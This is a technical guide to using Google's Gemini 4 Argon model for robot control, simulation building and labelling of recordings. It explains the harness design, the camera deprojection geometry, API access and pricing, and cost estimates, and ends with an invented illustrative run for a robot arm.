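# Gemini 4 Argon for robotics developers: zero-shot control, robot code and agentic workflows

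## What Google offers robot developers with Gemini 4 Argon

Gemini 4 Argon is a general-purpose AI model from Google that takes in text, images and video and produces text and computer code. Google markets it chiefly for programming, office work and cyber defence, but on 13 October 2026 it also published a guide to using the model with robots. *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics*, a post on Google's developer blog by the Google engineer Kanishka Rao (2026), gives prompts (written instructions to the model) with which Argon controls robots, builds simulations for them and labels their recordings. Developers can copy the prompts and adapt them to their own robots.

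Rao's post presents ways of applying Argon, the same model that programmers and office workers use, to robots. Google released no new robot model with the post. Rao calls Argon a "general-purpose physical reasoning model" and points to its score on ERQA, a test of spatial reasoning. Google published a similar guide in June 2025, *Gemini 2.5 for robotics and embodied intelligence* (Graesser and Xia, 2025). It offered prompts for using two earlier general models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, on robotics jobs such as finding and labelling the objects in a robot's camera feed.

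Rao sorts the Argon prompts into four areas. The first is robot control, in which Argon decides what a robot does next. In one example, Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot with an arm, steps on the pedal of a trash bin and drops soda cans into it. In another, a simple robotic arm sets a fallen mug upright and puts a crumpled napkin inside. Rao also counts a third example as control, although it uses no physical robot. Argon writes instructions for Gemini Omni, a video world model, which generates video of what would happen next given a scene and a described action. Argon checks frames of the video and rewrites its instructions until the robot hands in the video have lined up five Scrabble tiles to spell "ARGON".

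The second area is Real2Sim, which means building a simulation from photographs, video or measurements of a real scene. The result is a digital twin, a simulated copy of an object, robot or scene that includes its geometry and physics. Rao lists robot camera feeds, first-person video and even pencil-and-paper sketches as possible starting points.

Rao's "physical understanding" area covers work on recordings of robots. Argon describes or scores a recording so that developers can train on it (hindsight labelling), and it can estimate how close the robot was to success at each moment (a value function). The last area, research and self-improvement, covers prompts for improving a robot's movements, in simulation or through repeated trials on the hardware.

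Much of this work happens while no robot is moving. A developer who doesn't want a language model controlling a robot arm could still use Argon to build simulations or sort through existing recordings.

The control prompts also depend on software already being set up. The arm prompt has Argon send commands to a server on the developer's own computer, and the Spot prompt tells Argon to use an existing skill called "spot-mobile-manipulation". Without that server or skill, a developer who pastes in the prompt will get only text and code back, and the robot won't move.

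### From camera to motor

Robot software usually has four jobs: sensing, planning, issuing movement commands and controlling the motors. In the mug and napkin example, sensing provides a camera image, the arm's position and perhaps a signal that the gripper is holding something. Planning sets the order of the steps, since the mug has to be upright before the napkin can go in. Each movement command specifies an action, such as moving the gripper to a point above the table, turning it to a certain angle or closing it. Motor control then calculates the joint angles that put the gripper in position and adjusts the motors, typically hundreds of times a second or more, until the arm gets there.

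That last job grows with the number of degrees of freedom, the independent ways a robot or one of its parts can move. Spot has 12 in its legs and 6 in its arm. Even a short instruction like "Step on the pedal" requires coordinating all the legs so that the robot stays balanced on three of them.

In robotics, a policy is a program or trained network that turns what a robot senses into its next movements. It can be a few lines of code that an engineer wrote for one machine in one factory. Most robots still work in roughly that way. They run fixed programs, or a person steers them remotely, through narrow and repetitive sequences, as Carolina Parada (2026) observed in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, Google DeepMind's announcement of its current generation of robot models.

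A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a trained policy that takes images and an instruction, such as "put the watering can into the green bin", and outputs motor commands. One network therefore handles most of the steps from sensing to movement. Developers train VLAs on robot data. An important part of that data is demonstrations, which are recordings of a task done correctly, usually by a person steering the robot. To adapt a VLA to an unfamiliar robot or task, developers can fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples from that robot or task. Parada says that fine-tuning Google's smallest VLA for a new two-armed robot typically takes fewer than 200 examples and a few hours.

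An embodied reasoning model interprets the scene, plans the steps and tracks progress, but leaves the motor commands to other software. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes how developers declare the lower-level controls, which may be a VLA or a navigation program, as tools the model can call, and stream video, audio or text into it. The model calls a tool, checks the result and decides whether to continue or try again.

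The layer beneath the planner can vary a great deal. Hansen and Xu tested their planner with a VLA on a real robot, a VLA in simulation and a human operating the robot remotely. In a separate demonstration, the planner called Spot's own functions for walking and moving the arm to fetch a snack.

A trial on a Mercedes-Benz production line used the same division of labour. Apptronik's humanoid robot, Apollo 2, had to pick the right car parts out of containers and put them in trays. According to *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), a report in the Chinese trade publication 智东西, Google's embodied reasoning model followed the overall workflow while a VLA moved the hands and arms.

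Argon's place in this arrangement varies with the task. With the mug and napkin, it plans the task, as an embodied reasoning model would, and does part of the lower-level work by choosing the movement commands. With Spot, it also writes a simulation. When it labels recordings, it is not part of the control software.

In the arm example, though, Argon never sets a joint angle. Software between the model and the robot, usually called the harness, supplies the model with images and measurements and carries out the commands it returns. Rao's harness for the arm draws a grid with two-centimetre spacing onto the wrist camera's picture, so that Argon can read the mug's position in real distances. It also offers a list of motion primitives, which are ready-made movement commands, such as "grasp at this point" or "move until contact", that the model can call with numbers filled in.

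Argon controls the arm in a closed loop. After each command, the harness returns a new picture so that Argon can see the result before it chooses the next movement. The prompt includes an instruction to look again and recover if a grasp fails. In an open loop, Argon would write the whole sequence in advance and run it without looking, so a mug that rolled two centimetres would spoil every later movement.

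Closed loops can run at very different speeds, which is one reason specialised robot models exist. The motors correct themselves many times a second. Argon corrects itself once per turn, after it has received a picture and worked out a reply. That is fast enough for handling a mug lying on a table, but too slow for catching one. Hansen and Xu put much of their effort into this problem. Their model connects through a streaming interface built for quick responses and can work out the next step while the robot carries out the current one.

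### Two meanings of "zero-shot"

Rao's heading for the arm example is "Zero-shot control". In machine learning, "zero-shot" means that a model does something it had no training examples for. People in robotics use the term both strictly and loosely.

Strictly, zero-shot control means that a model does a robot task without being trained on examples of that task or that robot. The mug and napkin tasks fit this definition. Argon gets the camera picture, the measurements and the list of primitives, then starts work on the real arm.

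In the looser usage, a robot counts as zero-shot if nobody recorded demonstrations on it, even if it practised beforehand, usually in simulation. In the trash bin task, which fits this usage, Argon built a digital twin of the bin, with its pedal and lid, in the physics simulator MuJoCo and practised there before Spot stepped on the real pedal. Rao writes that Spot is learning "a new skill", which seems a better description than "zero-shot", a term Rao does not use for this task.

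Antipov (2026), in the Russian news report *Робот посмотрел одно видео и научился новому трюку*, describes another Google demonstration, in which an Apollo humanoid learned to play cornhole, a game of throwing small bags at a hole in a sloping board. Argon received one video of a person throwing, worked out where things were, and wrote a simulation in which the robot could practise throws that suited its own joints and motors. Google says the robot then made seven successful throws in a row, but it has not published how many attempts came before them. Saying that Apollo "learned from one video" is accurate in that nobody steered it through a throw, but it leaves out the practice. Antipov adds that the video did not replace Gemini's earlier training or the robot's existing software.

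Strict zero-shot control can begin as soon as the harness works. Practice also needs a simulation accurate enough that a movement that works there also works on the real machine. Roboticists call the remaining difference between the simulation and the real machine the sim-to-real gap. Even a pedal that is stiffer than its simulated copy can contribute to it.

Claims about VLAs need the same care. Google DeepMind says on its *Gemini Robotics 2* product page that its VLA can complete tasks it wasn't trained for. That may well be true, but a VLA has learned from a great deal of robot data before it is given a new task. "Zero-shot" there means that the task is new to the model, which may already have been trained on a lot of data from the same robot.

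### Argon beside Google's robot models

Google released four specialised robot models between July and November 2026, three of them before Argon. On 30 July, Parada announced an embodied reasoning model and two VLAs. The reasoning model replaced April's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, which Google DeepMind (2026) had already described as a high-level planner that calls VLAs and other functions as tools. On 10 November, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced a newer VLA. It covers robots from tabletop models to full humanoids, according to Google DeepMind's product page, also titled *Gemini Robotics 2.5*.

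| Model | Role | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | Embodied reasoning model: plans tasks and calls other software to move the robot | 30 July |
| Gemini Robotics 2 | VLA: turns images and instructions into motor commands | 30 July |
| Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 | Smaller VLA that runs on the robot itself, without a network connection | 30 July |
| Gemini 4 Argon | General-purpose model, usable for planning, code, simulation and labelling | Announced 30 September, general release 13 October |
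| Gemini Robotics 2.5 | VLA, successor to Gemini Robotics 2 | 10 November |

"Gemini Robotics 2.5", a robot model from November 2026, is easy to confuse with "Gemini 2.5", the older general-purpose model that is the subject of the 2025 prompts. They share only the family name. "ER" in a model's name always means it is the planner.

Argon does not replace the specialised models, and Google used it to help make the latest one, Gemini Robotics 2.5. 智东西 reports that Argon built digital twins from images of real scenes and generated thousands of varied practice runs in them, which Google combined with real demonstrations to train the model. Argon also analysed videos of failed attempts, suggested what had gone wrong, and tested fixes in simulation and on real robots. These are the Real2Sim and self-improvement workflows from Rao's post, applied here to improve a VLA.

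Reports differ on when Argon came out, mainly because Google released it in two stages. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the model on 30 September as "rolling out soon". *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders* (Riley, 2026) reported that vetted members of Google's Fairwind Program, a scheme for organisations that defend computer networks, could already use it that day. A September release date presumably refers to this early access.

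On 13 October, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced the model's general release to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers in a second post also called *Gemini 4 Argon*. Oberoi (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon is finally here*, also describes a wide release a fortnight after the first announcement, and says developers get access through a paid tier. Antipov gives 13 October as the day Google presented Argon, which matches the general release but not the first announcement. A Reuters report, as quoted in Slashdot's *Google Launches Flagship AI Model Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), says the model came out "on Wednesday", but Slashdot posted the quotation on Tuesday 13 October, so the weekday is probably a mistake.

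Rao's robotics post appeared on the day of the general release, so developers with paid access could try its prompts immediately. Google announced Gemini Robotics 2.5 nearly a month later.

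## Getting access, choosing a model and estimating the cost

A robot program sends pictures to Argon and receives commands through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. Google offers two APIs for Argon, and either can drive a robot. Individual developers usually use the Gemini API and create an access key for it in Google AI Studio, a website for trying out prompts. Companies can use the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, part of Google Cloud, which can add dedicated support and reserved capacity, according to Google's API price page. Argon has no free tier, as Faisal (2026) reported in *Google Doubles Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon Prices as Introductory Rates End*, so a developer needs a paid account.

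Google AI Pro and Ultra subscribers can also use Argon without an API, through the Gemini app and AI Mode in Google Search, according to *AI 模型 Gemini 4 Argon 觀看影片學習 助機器人精準投擲* (何, 2026). These chat windows are fine for asking about a photograph or drafting code, but they don't connect to a robot.

Antigravity, Google's programming environment, is more useful here because its AI agents can run commands on the developer's computer. Rao's robot-arm prompt has Argon write its commands for curl, a small program that sends requests to a server, so an Antigravity agent could probably run them unchanged. Only AI Ultra subscribers can use Argon in Antigravity, according to Radar Digital's *Google releases Gemini 4 Argon and announces API price increase* (2026).

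Google also sells an "Antigravity Agent" through the Gemini API. This agent runs in a sandbox, an isolated computer in Google's cloud. The address in Rao's prompt, 127.0.0.1, always refers to the computer that uses it, so the agent would connect to the sandbox instead of the arm on the developer's desk.

A program must also give the model's exact name. ModelIndex's *Gemini 4 Argon API Pricing & Speed* (2026), a price comparison, lists it as "google/gemini-4-argon". The "google/" prefix is probably the site's own label for the company, which would make the name "gemini-4-argon", in the same style as "gemini-3.8-flash" on Google's price page. Developers can check this by using the API to list the models open to their account.

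Paid accounts get higher rate limits. A single arm that sends a request every few seconds is unlikely to reach them, but a script that labels thousands of recordings might. On the enterprise platform, Google Cloud charges 10% more for requests that don't go through its global endpoint, so a company that has to keep its camera images in one region should budget for that. It should also check Google's terms for restrictions on safety-critical work.

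The service also has to stay up while the robot is working. On 15 October, two days after the general release, ModelIndex showed 82.6% uptime for Argon through AI Studio and 99.4% through Google Cloud's global endpoint (listed as Vertex). Figures from so soon after a launch are rarely typical, but a control program still needs a safe way to stop when a reply doesn't come.

### Which robot models are open

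The planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2, is the easiest of Google's specialised robot models to get. Hansen and Xu released it to all developers through the Gemini API and AI Studio, and to selected customers on the enterprise platform. Its API name is "gemini-robotics-er-2-preview" for ordinary requests and "gemini-robotics-er-2-streaming-preview" for a connection that stays open for continuous video and sound.

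Both versions have a free tier, so ER 2 is a cheap way to find out whether a camera and server work at all. But Google warns that preview models have tighter rate limits and may change before they become stable, so a setup that works in December may need retesting after an update. On the free tier, but not the paid tier, Google also uses what developers send to improve its products, so anyone filming inside a home or a factory would probably rather pay.

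The VLAs, which move the robot directly, are harder to get. In July Parada said that Gemini Robotics 2 and the smaller On-Device 2 were available to early-access partners. Developers can apply through a waitlist, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind unveils Gemini Robotics 2 to power robots of all shapes*. Google DeepMind's product page, *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2*, lists that model's status as "Trusted testers".

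Gemini Robotics 2.5, which Parada calls Google's most capable VLA, is not in Google Cloud's price tables for the Gemini 3 and Gemini 4 families, so developers should expect to apply for access. Most developers will choose between ER 2 and a general model such as Argon, and use their own software to move the robot.

### What the developer has to supply

Rao's control prompts assume a good deal of equipment and software that doesn't come with the model:

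- A robot, with its maker's software for controlling the motors.
- A calibrated camera. Calibration means measuring where the camera sits and how its lens maps the scene, so that software can turn a point in the picture into a position on the table.
- A control server on the developer's computer, to act as the harness.
- The motion primitives behind that server, including the geometry that turns "grasp here" into joint angles.
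- A program that calls the API, or an agent that can run the commands Argon writes.
- For tasks that Argon practises first, a physics simulator such as MuJoCo, which is free and open source.
- For the trash bin task, a Spot robot and the "spot-mobile-manipulation" skill.

For a common arm, the maker's software may already handle the joint angles. An existing camera calibration is harder to reuse, since it depends on how the developer has mounted the camera. If the grid on the picture is off by two centimetres, every grasp will be too, even if Argon reads the numbers correctly.

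Developers who only want to build simulations or label recordings can skip most of this list. They need the photographs or recordings, an API account and, for simulations, the simulator.

Rao published the three control examples as prompts and videos. The arm prompt gives the server's address and a dozen commands with sample values, which is enough detail to serve as a specification, but the developer has to write the code that carries out the commands. The Spot prompt is three sentences long and relies almost entirely on the skill it names. The Scrabble-tile prompt is a template with a blank for the goal, and using it requires a program that connects Argon with Gemini Omni.

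Hansen and Xu published the code for their snack-fetching Spot on GitHub, along with other examples. The program calls ER 2 rather than Argon and doesn't make Spot balance on three legs. But it connects a Gemini model to Spot's own functions, which is a large part of what someone rebuilding the missing skill would need.

### Prices, and whether Argon is the right model

Google charges by the token, a unit of text that is often a short word or a piece of a longer one. Pictures, video and sound also count as tokens. The developer sends input tokens, and the model produces output tokens.

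Google Cloud lists Argon at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens through 30 November 2026, and at $4 and $20 from 1 December. Faisal reported on 1 December that the higher prices had taken effect on the Gemini API too. Articles from October often give the lower prices first, and a budget based on those is now half what it should be.

The table gives standard prices for December 2026 in dollars per million tokens. "Cached input" is text that the model has recently processed and can reuse.

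| Model | Input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.00 | 0.20 | 20.00 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 4.00 | 0.20 | 20.00 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 3.00 | 0.15 | 15.00 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 1.50 | 0.075 | 7.50 |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 (doubles on 1 January 2027) | 1.00 | 0.10 | 5.00 |

Carbon, Neon and Hydrogen joined the Gemini 4 family after Argon. Carbon is the most capable of the four, according to Faisal. It is a version of Argon that Google adapted to spend more time reasoning through problems in programming, science and security. Paying API developers have had access to it since 10 November. It costs the same per token as Argon, so it is worth trying for writing a simulation or debugging robot code. It is less suitable for controlling an arm directly, because longer reasoning delays each command.

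Neon costs a quarter less than Argon. Programs that rely on cached input will lose part of that saving from 12 January 2027, when Google starts charging $3.75 per million tokens to store text in Neon's cache. Argon's price table lists no such charge.

General rankings don't help much with this choice. Carbon scored 59 at launch on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used ranking, and Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon (high)* lists Argon at 53. The index combines ten tests, mostly of office work, programming, science and factual knowledge, and none involves a robot. Argon's 87% on ERQA is more relevant, though ERQA is a question-and-answer test and doesn't involve a robot either.

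Argon is the sensible first choice for the arm prompt because Rao wrote the prompt for that model. A developer can then run the same task with Neon and ER 2 and keep the cheapest model that completes it. ER 2 currently costs a quarter as much as Argon, and from January it will cost half as much as Argon.

Google also sells Argon at other speeds. Batch and flex requests cost half the standard price, but the answers may take a while to arrive. They are suitable for labelling recordings overnight but not for controlling a robot. Priority requests cost 80% more than standard ones.

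### Estimating the cost of a task

Suppose the mug and napkin task takes 12 calls to Argon, each with 6,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens. None of these numbers is measured. Twelve calls is plausible because Rao's prompt allows between 8 and 20 calls in its most careful mode and as few as two in its quickest.

The task then uses 72,000 input tokens and 6,000 output tokens. At the launch prices, the input cost about $0.14 and the output $0.06, for a total of $0.20. At the December prices, the total is $0.41.

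Small changes in the assumptions move this figure a lot. Each row below changes one thing and leaves the rest of the example alone.

| Change to the example | Until 30 November | Since 1 December |
|---|---|---|
| No change | $0.20 | $0.41 |
| 2,000 reasoning tokens added to each call | $0.44 | $0.89 |
| One more picture in each call, at 1,120 tokens | $0.23 | $0.46 |
| Conversation grows by 1,500 tokens with each call | $0.40 | $0.80 |
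| 4,000 of the 6,000 input tokens come from the cache after the first call | $0.12 | $0.24 |

Reasoning tokens affect the cost most. Argon generates them while working through a problem before it answers, and Google bills them at the output price. Rao's prompt asks for one sentence and a command, but that limits only the visible reply. Artificial Analysis found that Argon, at its high reasoning setting, produced 110 million tokens over the whole index, compared with a median of 82 million for comparable models. The API reports how many reasoning tokens each request used, so a developer can replace the assumed 2,000 with a measured figure after a few trials.

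Pictures add little to the cost. Google Cloud lists token counts for several other models, from 258 per picture in its live streaming service to 1,120 in some of its image models. At 1,120 tokens, an extra picture in every call adds about 5 cents to the task.

Resending old pictures can cost more than sending new ones. A simple control program sends Argon the whole conversation with every call, so the twelfth call includes eleven outdated views of the table. In the example, this nearly doubles the bill. The program can avoid this by replacing earlier pictures with a short note of what happened. With the streaming service that ER 2 uses, Google bills the accumulated conversation again at every turn, up to a limit that the developer can set.

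Caching lowers the cost. When a request begins with the same content as an earlier one, Google can reuse its earlier processing and charge 95% less for that part. Putting fixed instructions, such as the list of commands, first and the new picture last therefore lets more of the request qualify for the discount. Caching doesn't reduce the cost of reasoning tokens. With caching and the 2,000 reasoning tokens, the example costs $0.72.

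These prices are per attempt, so if the arm succeeds half the time, each success costs twice as much. At 200 attempts a day, the basic example costs about $82 a day and the version with reasoning tokens about $178. That expense is minor for a few afternoons of experiments but significant for an arm that works all day.

Reasoning takes time as well as money. ModelIndex measured about 2.2 seconds before Argon's reply began and 105 tokens per second after that. At that speed, 2,000 reasoning tokens in each call would take 19 seconds, adding nearly four minutes to the 12-call task.

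Writing code for a simulation produces far more output per call than moving an arm. Faisal assumes that a typical coding-agent call uses 20,000 input and 5,000 output tokens. That now costs $0.18, so a simulation that took 50 such calls would cost about $9. Google doesn't normally charge for failed requests, but if the connection times out after a reply has passed 32,000 tokens, it may charge for the output already produced.

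Steering a video model is probably the most expensive of Rao's examples. Gemini Omni Flash, the version of Omni that Google sells through the API, costs about 10 cents per second of video and is only available to paid accounts. Rao's Scrabble video took 33 steps. If we assume that each step needed five seconds of new video, the video would cost about $17, plus the cost of Argon's tokens.

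## Controlling a robot arm without training it first

In Rao's example of zero-shot control, "a simple robotic arm" has to stand a fallen mug up and put a crumpled napkin inside. The video's file name, "yam_control", suggests that the arm is a YAM, a small arm for research labs. It has a two-jawed gripper and a wrist camera.

### The loop between Argon and the arm

The first request to Argon contains the prompt and two files. "wrist_cam.png" is a picture from the wrist camera with a grid and other marks on it, and "obs.json" holds the arm's current measurements as text.

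The harness is a server on the developer's computer with two endpoints. A request to "/obs" returns the gripper's position, whether it is holding anything, a status message, the workspace (presumably the area the arm may move in) and the location of the newest picture. A request to "/plan" makes the arm move.

Every turn follows the same steps:

1. Argon examines the picture and the measurements.
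2. It replies with one sentence about what it sees and a curl command that contains the next movements. Its first reply also includes a plan for the whole task.
3. The developer's program runs the command, and the server moves the arm.
4. The server takes a new picture, draws the marks on it and reports whether the movement worked.
5. The program sends the picture and the report to Argon, which checks them before it chooses the next movement.

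The developer has to fill two small gaps. The server returns only the picture's location on disk. An agent in Antigravity can open that file, but a program that calls the API has to load the picture and attach it to the next request. Rao's prompt lists the movements as lines of Python but doesn't include a complete curl request. Adding one would show Argon the correct format.

### The marks on the picture

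Rao's harness draws four kinds of marks on the wrist camera's picture:

- A grid with yellow numbers shows positions on a horizontal plane, with a line every 2 cm.
- A cyan cross shows the pinch point, where the two jaws would meet if they closed now.
- Cyan brackets on either side of the cross show how far apart the jaws are and the line along which they close.
- A green line shows which way the object's long side points.

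The prompt also defines the axes. Up in the picture is +X, which points away from the robot's base, left in the picture is +Y, and height above the table is +Z.

The grid lets Argon find the napkin and read its position from the nearest numbers. Without it, Argon would have to work out where the camera is, how its lens distorts the view and how far away the table is before it could give a position in centimetres. The brackets simplify the grasp because if they fit around the napkin in the picture, the jaws should fit around the real one.

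The grid shows centimetres, but the commands take metres, so a mug at 35 on the grid becomes `x=0.35`. A server that rejects positions outside the workspace will catch most misplaced decimal points.

Experiments with similar harnesses suggest that marks like these matter a lot, at least for weaker models. In *VLMs are Native Action Models*, Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) drew the gripper's axes on the wrist camera's picture and told the model the distance to the nearest surface ahead. They used Qwen-3.8-27B, a fairly small general model, with a real UR3 arm and no training on robot movements. The arm succeeded in 79.4% of attempts over six tasks, with 30 attempts at each. When the researchers removed either the axes or the distance, it never succeeded.

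Success rates for individual tasks varied widely around the average. The arm closed a laptop every time and picked up a block in 90% of attempts, but it put a banana on a plate in only 67% and folded a towel in 33%. The mug and napkin task is probably closer in difficulty to the banana task than to the laptop task, since the arm has to carry two things and put each one in the right place.

Stronger models depend less on the marks. *VIA* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gave several models a screen where they could place a virtual gripper and check its position before the real one moved. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 60 attempts at six simulated tasks with this screen and in 93% without it. Weaker models did much worse without it. Rao published no test of Argon without the grid, so nobody outside Google knows how much of the result depends on the grid.

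Stating the directions in the prompt prevents a simpler mistake. In one simulated task in *Toward Agentic Robotics* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), the robot's right was on the left of the picture, and a short note about this cleared up the confusion. A developer who mounts the camera the other way round would need to change the corresponding lines in Rao's prompt.

A harness can also work without measurements in centimetres. *Show-Harness* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the model written rules for turning a picture into small steps. For example, if the part to grasp is to the left of the gripper in the wrist view, the model chooses a step to the left, and if it is centred between the jaws, the model chooses a step down. This doesn't require an accurate grid, but the arm probably needs more steps, and therefore more calls, to reach the object.

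### Turning a point in the picture into a position

Argon can estimate a position from the grid accurately enough for many grasps. For a more exact position, it can call `deproject`, which converts a point in the picture to a position on the table.

A picture alone can't supply that position. A crumb close to the lens and a plate far below it can appear at the same point if both are on the same straight line, or ray, from the camera. To choose one place on the ray, the harness needs another fact. Rao's version uses the height of a horizontal plane, and the target is where the ray meets that plane.

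Let `c` be the camera's position, `d` the direction of the ray and `h` the height of the plane. Every point on the ray can be written as `c + s·d`, where the number `s` grows with the distance from the camera. The height of such a point is `c_z + s·d_z`, with `z` marking the vertical part. The ray meets the plane where this height equals `h`, so:

`s = (h − c_z) ÷ d_z`

Putting this value of `s` back into `c + s·d` gives the target's X and Y. The harness computes `c` and `d` from the camera's calibration and the arm's current joint angles.

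If the camera looks almost sideways, `d_z` is close to zero and a tiny error in the image causes a large error in the calculated position. The wrist camera tilts with the gripper, so Argon should measure positions while the gripper points down.

For a camera that points straight down, the formula becomes a simple proportion:

`distance on the plane = camera height above the plane × distance from the picture's centre ÷ focal length`

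The focal length describes how strongly the lens magnifies. Here it is easiest to measure in image widths, the same unit used for the distance from the picture's centre.

Rao's sample command is `deproject(u=0.52, v=0.48, z_plane=0.015)`. If `u` runs from 0 at the left edge of the image to 1 at the right, the target is 0.02 image widths to the right of the centre. The plane is 1.5 cm above the table. Rao doesn't give the camera's height or focal length, but if the camera were 20 cm above the table, it would be 18.5 cm above the plane. With a focal length of 0.9 image widths, the target would then be 18.5 × 0.02 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.41 cm to the right of the point directly below the camera.

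With these values, the picture covers about 21 cm from side to side at the height of the plane, or roughly ten grid squares. Four millimetres is a fifth of a square's width, so it is hard to read from the grid by eye.

The result is accurate only if the height is correct. Suppose the target is 0.3 image widths from the centre and 4 cm higher than the plane, as part of a mug might be. The harness calculates 18.5 × 0.3 ÷ 0.9 = 6.2 cm from the centre. But the camera is only 14.5 cm above the target, so the true distance is 14.5 × 0.3 ÷ 0.9 = 4.8 cm, and the gripper goes about 13 mm too far out. If the open jaws leave 1 cm of room on each side of the object, one jaw will land on top of the object.

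For a target 0.02 widths from the centre, the same 4 cm mistake shifts the measured position by less than 1 mm, and at the exact centre it has no effect. Pointing the camera at an object before measuring its position therefore helps, and all three of Rao's suggested sequences start this way.

The grid has the same weakness because the harness draws it at a single height, which the sample command also sets to 1.5 cm. That is about right for the middle of a crumpled napkin, but the top of a mug lying on its side may be 7 cm above the table. Argon should therefore request a higher grid before it reads the mug's position.

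According to Google's *Gemini Robotics ER* documentation, the embodied reasoning models can locate an object and return a point in the picture for other software to use, so Argon doesn't have to find the point itself. A developer who combines these models with Argon should check the order and scale of the numbers. Graesser and Xia's 2025 prompts give the vertical position first, on a scale from 0 to 1000, so Rao's sample point would be [480, 520]. If the program swaps the two numbers, this target moves by only about 1 cm, so the mistake can go unnoticed until an object is further from the centre.

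### The commands Argon can use

Rao lists a dozen commands and gives sample values for eight. Most of the commands correspond to a stage in picking something up and putting it down.

- `look_at` moves the wrist until the camera views a chosen point. It also sets the height of the grid.
- `deproject` turns a point in the picture into X and Y, as above. The arm doesn't move.
- `grasp` goes to a position and closes the jaws. Argon supplies the height, the angle of the object's long side and the tilt of the gripper. A tilt of 90° means straight down, and anything under 60° means a slanted approach along the line of the fingers.
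- `place` carries the object to a position and lets go at a chosen height. `place_until_contact` lowers it until it touches something first.
- `goto` moves the gripper to an exact position and tilt, and `move_by` shifts it by a small amount from where it is.
- `move_until_contact` moves slowly in one direction until the gripper, or whatever it is holding, meets resistance.
- `open_gripper` releases the object, and `close_gripper` closes the jaws without moving the arm.
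- `home` returns the arm to its starting position, and `done` ends the task.

The contact commands probably work without a touch sensor. When the gripper presses against the table, it falls behind the position the software told it to reach. With the sample values `max_lag=0.012` and `relief=0.002`, the harness presumably treats a gap of 12 mm as contact and then backs the arm off by 2 mm. Argon therefore doesn't need the exact height of the table or the mug. It can move the mug to roughly the right place and let the harness find the surface.

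The sample speeds are also conservative. The arm moves at 10 cm per second through open space and at 3 cm per second when feeling for contact.

Commands like these make Argon's job easier. *CaP-X* (Fu, Yu et al., 2026) compared models that wrote robot programs using detailed ready-made commands with models that had only simpler ones. The ready-made commands handled perception and geometry, so the model mostly had to put the steps in order. Models with simpler commands could catch up if they saw the results and tried again over several turns. Rao's harness gives Argon both kinds of help, a `grasp` command and a new picture after it runs.

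### How often Argon should look

Rao's prompt offers three patterns and has Argon choose one in its first reply. In the coarse pattern, Argon looks, grasps, places and finishes. In the hover pattern, the gripper stops 4 cm above the table so Argon can check whether the brackets fit around the object. In the fine pattern, Argon makes many small movements and checks the picture after each one, a technique called visual servoing.

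The waiting times in the table are estimates based on the launch speed in the previous section, and the cost estimates use that section's example at December prices. These estimates leave out reasoning tokens and the time the arm spends moving.

| Pattern | Calls | Waiting for replies | Cost | When Argon can notice an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 2–4 | 14–28 s | $0.07–0.14 | After a grasp or placement has gone wrong |
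| Hover | 4–7 | 28–49 s | $0.14–0.24 | Before the jaws close |
| Fine | 8–20 | 56–140 s | $0.27–0.68 | After each small movement |

The coarse pattern can cover four steps in as few as two calls because one plan can apparently hold several commands. Each of the three sequences contains only one grasp, but the mug and napkin task needs two, so the actual number of calls may be higher.

The coarse pattern is reasonable for a soft object with plenty of space around it, such as a napkin, because the arm can try again if it misses. The hover pattern is better for objects that roll or fall over. Standing a mug up requires something closer to the fine pattern, because the arm has to tilt the mug and lower it gently.

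Checking every grasp doesn't always save calls. Suppose a hover adds one call and prevents every failure, while each failed grasp, including a failed retry, adds two calls, one to look again and one to retry. The hover then reduces the total only if more than a third of unchecked grasps would fail. It can still be worthwhile at a lower failure rate if a failed grasp could break something.

The ability to change the plan matters more than the number of calls. *MotorMind* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested a harness in which a general model specifies movements in millimetres and a fixed controller carries them out. The harness completed 66.7% of simulated tasks, but only 36.7% without the ability to replan after something went wrong. Rao's instruction to look again after a failed grasp, which the server reports as `grasp_failed`, applies to all three patterns.

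Argon also needs a record of its earlier steps. In the experiments by Yi and colleagues, removing this record reduced the average from 79.4% to 64.4%, and the score on the two-stage banana task fell from 67% to zero. So if the program removes old pictures to save money, the short notes that replace them matter.

Turning off reasoning is riskier still. The same arm's average fell to 11.7% when the model answered without working through the problem first.

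For a task that the arm will repeat many times, it may be better to run a finished program than to call the model during each attempt. Lai and colleagues found that robots running finished programs took 31 to 35 seconds per attempt on simulated memory tasks, while designs that called a model during the attempt took 43 to 327 seconds. The finished programs still checked the camera and gripper, and could retry a movement without waiting for a model to reply.

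### An illustrative run

Rao published a video of the arm but no log of its commands. The run below is invented to show how the loop could work. It assumes a mug 7 cm wide and 8 cm tall and gives positions in centimetres as (X, Y).

| Call | Argon's command | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `look_at` (35, 13) | The mug is in the middle of the picture, with its mouth to the left. |
| 2 | `grasp` at (35, 13) | The status is `grasp_failed`. One jaw touched the mug and it rolled. |
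| 3 | `look_at` (35, 13) | The mug is now at (37, 13). |
| 4 | `goto` a point 2 cm above the mug | The brackets fit around the mug. |
| 5 | `grasp` at (37, 13) | The gripper is holding the mug. |
| 6 | `goto` (30, 5), with the gripper pointing left and 25° below horizontal | The mug's mouth points up, but the mug leans by 25°. |
| 7 | `move_until_contact` downwards, then `open_gripper`, then `move_by` backwards | The mug touches the table and rocks onto its base. |
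| 8 | `look_at` (30, 5), with the grid at the height of the rim | The mug is upright at (30, 3). |
| 9 | `look_at` (24, −6), with the grid at 1.5 cm | The napkin is at (24, −7). |
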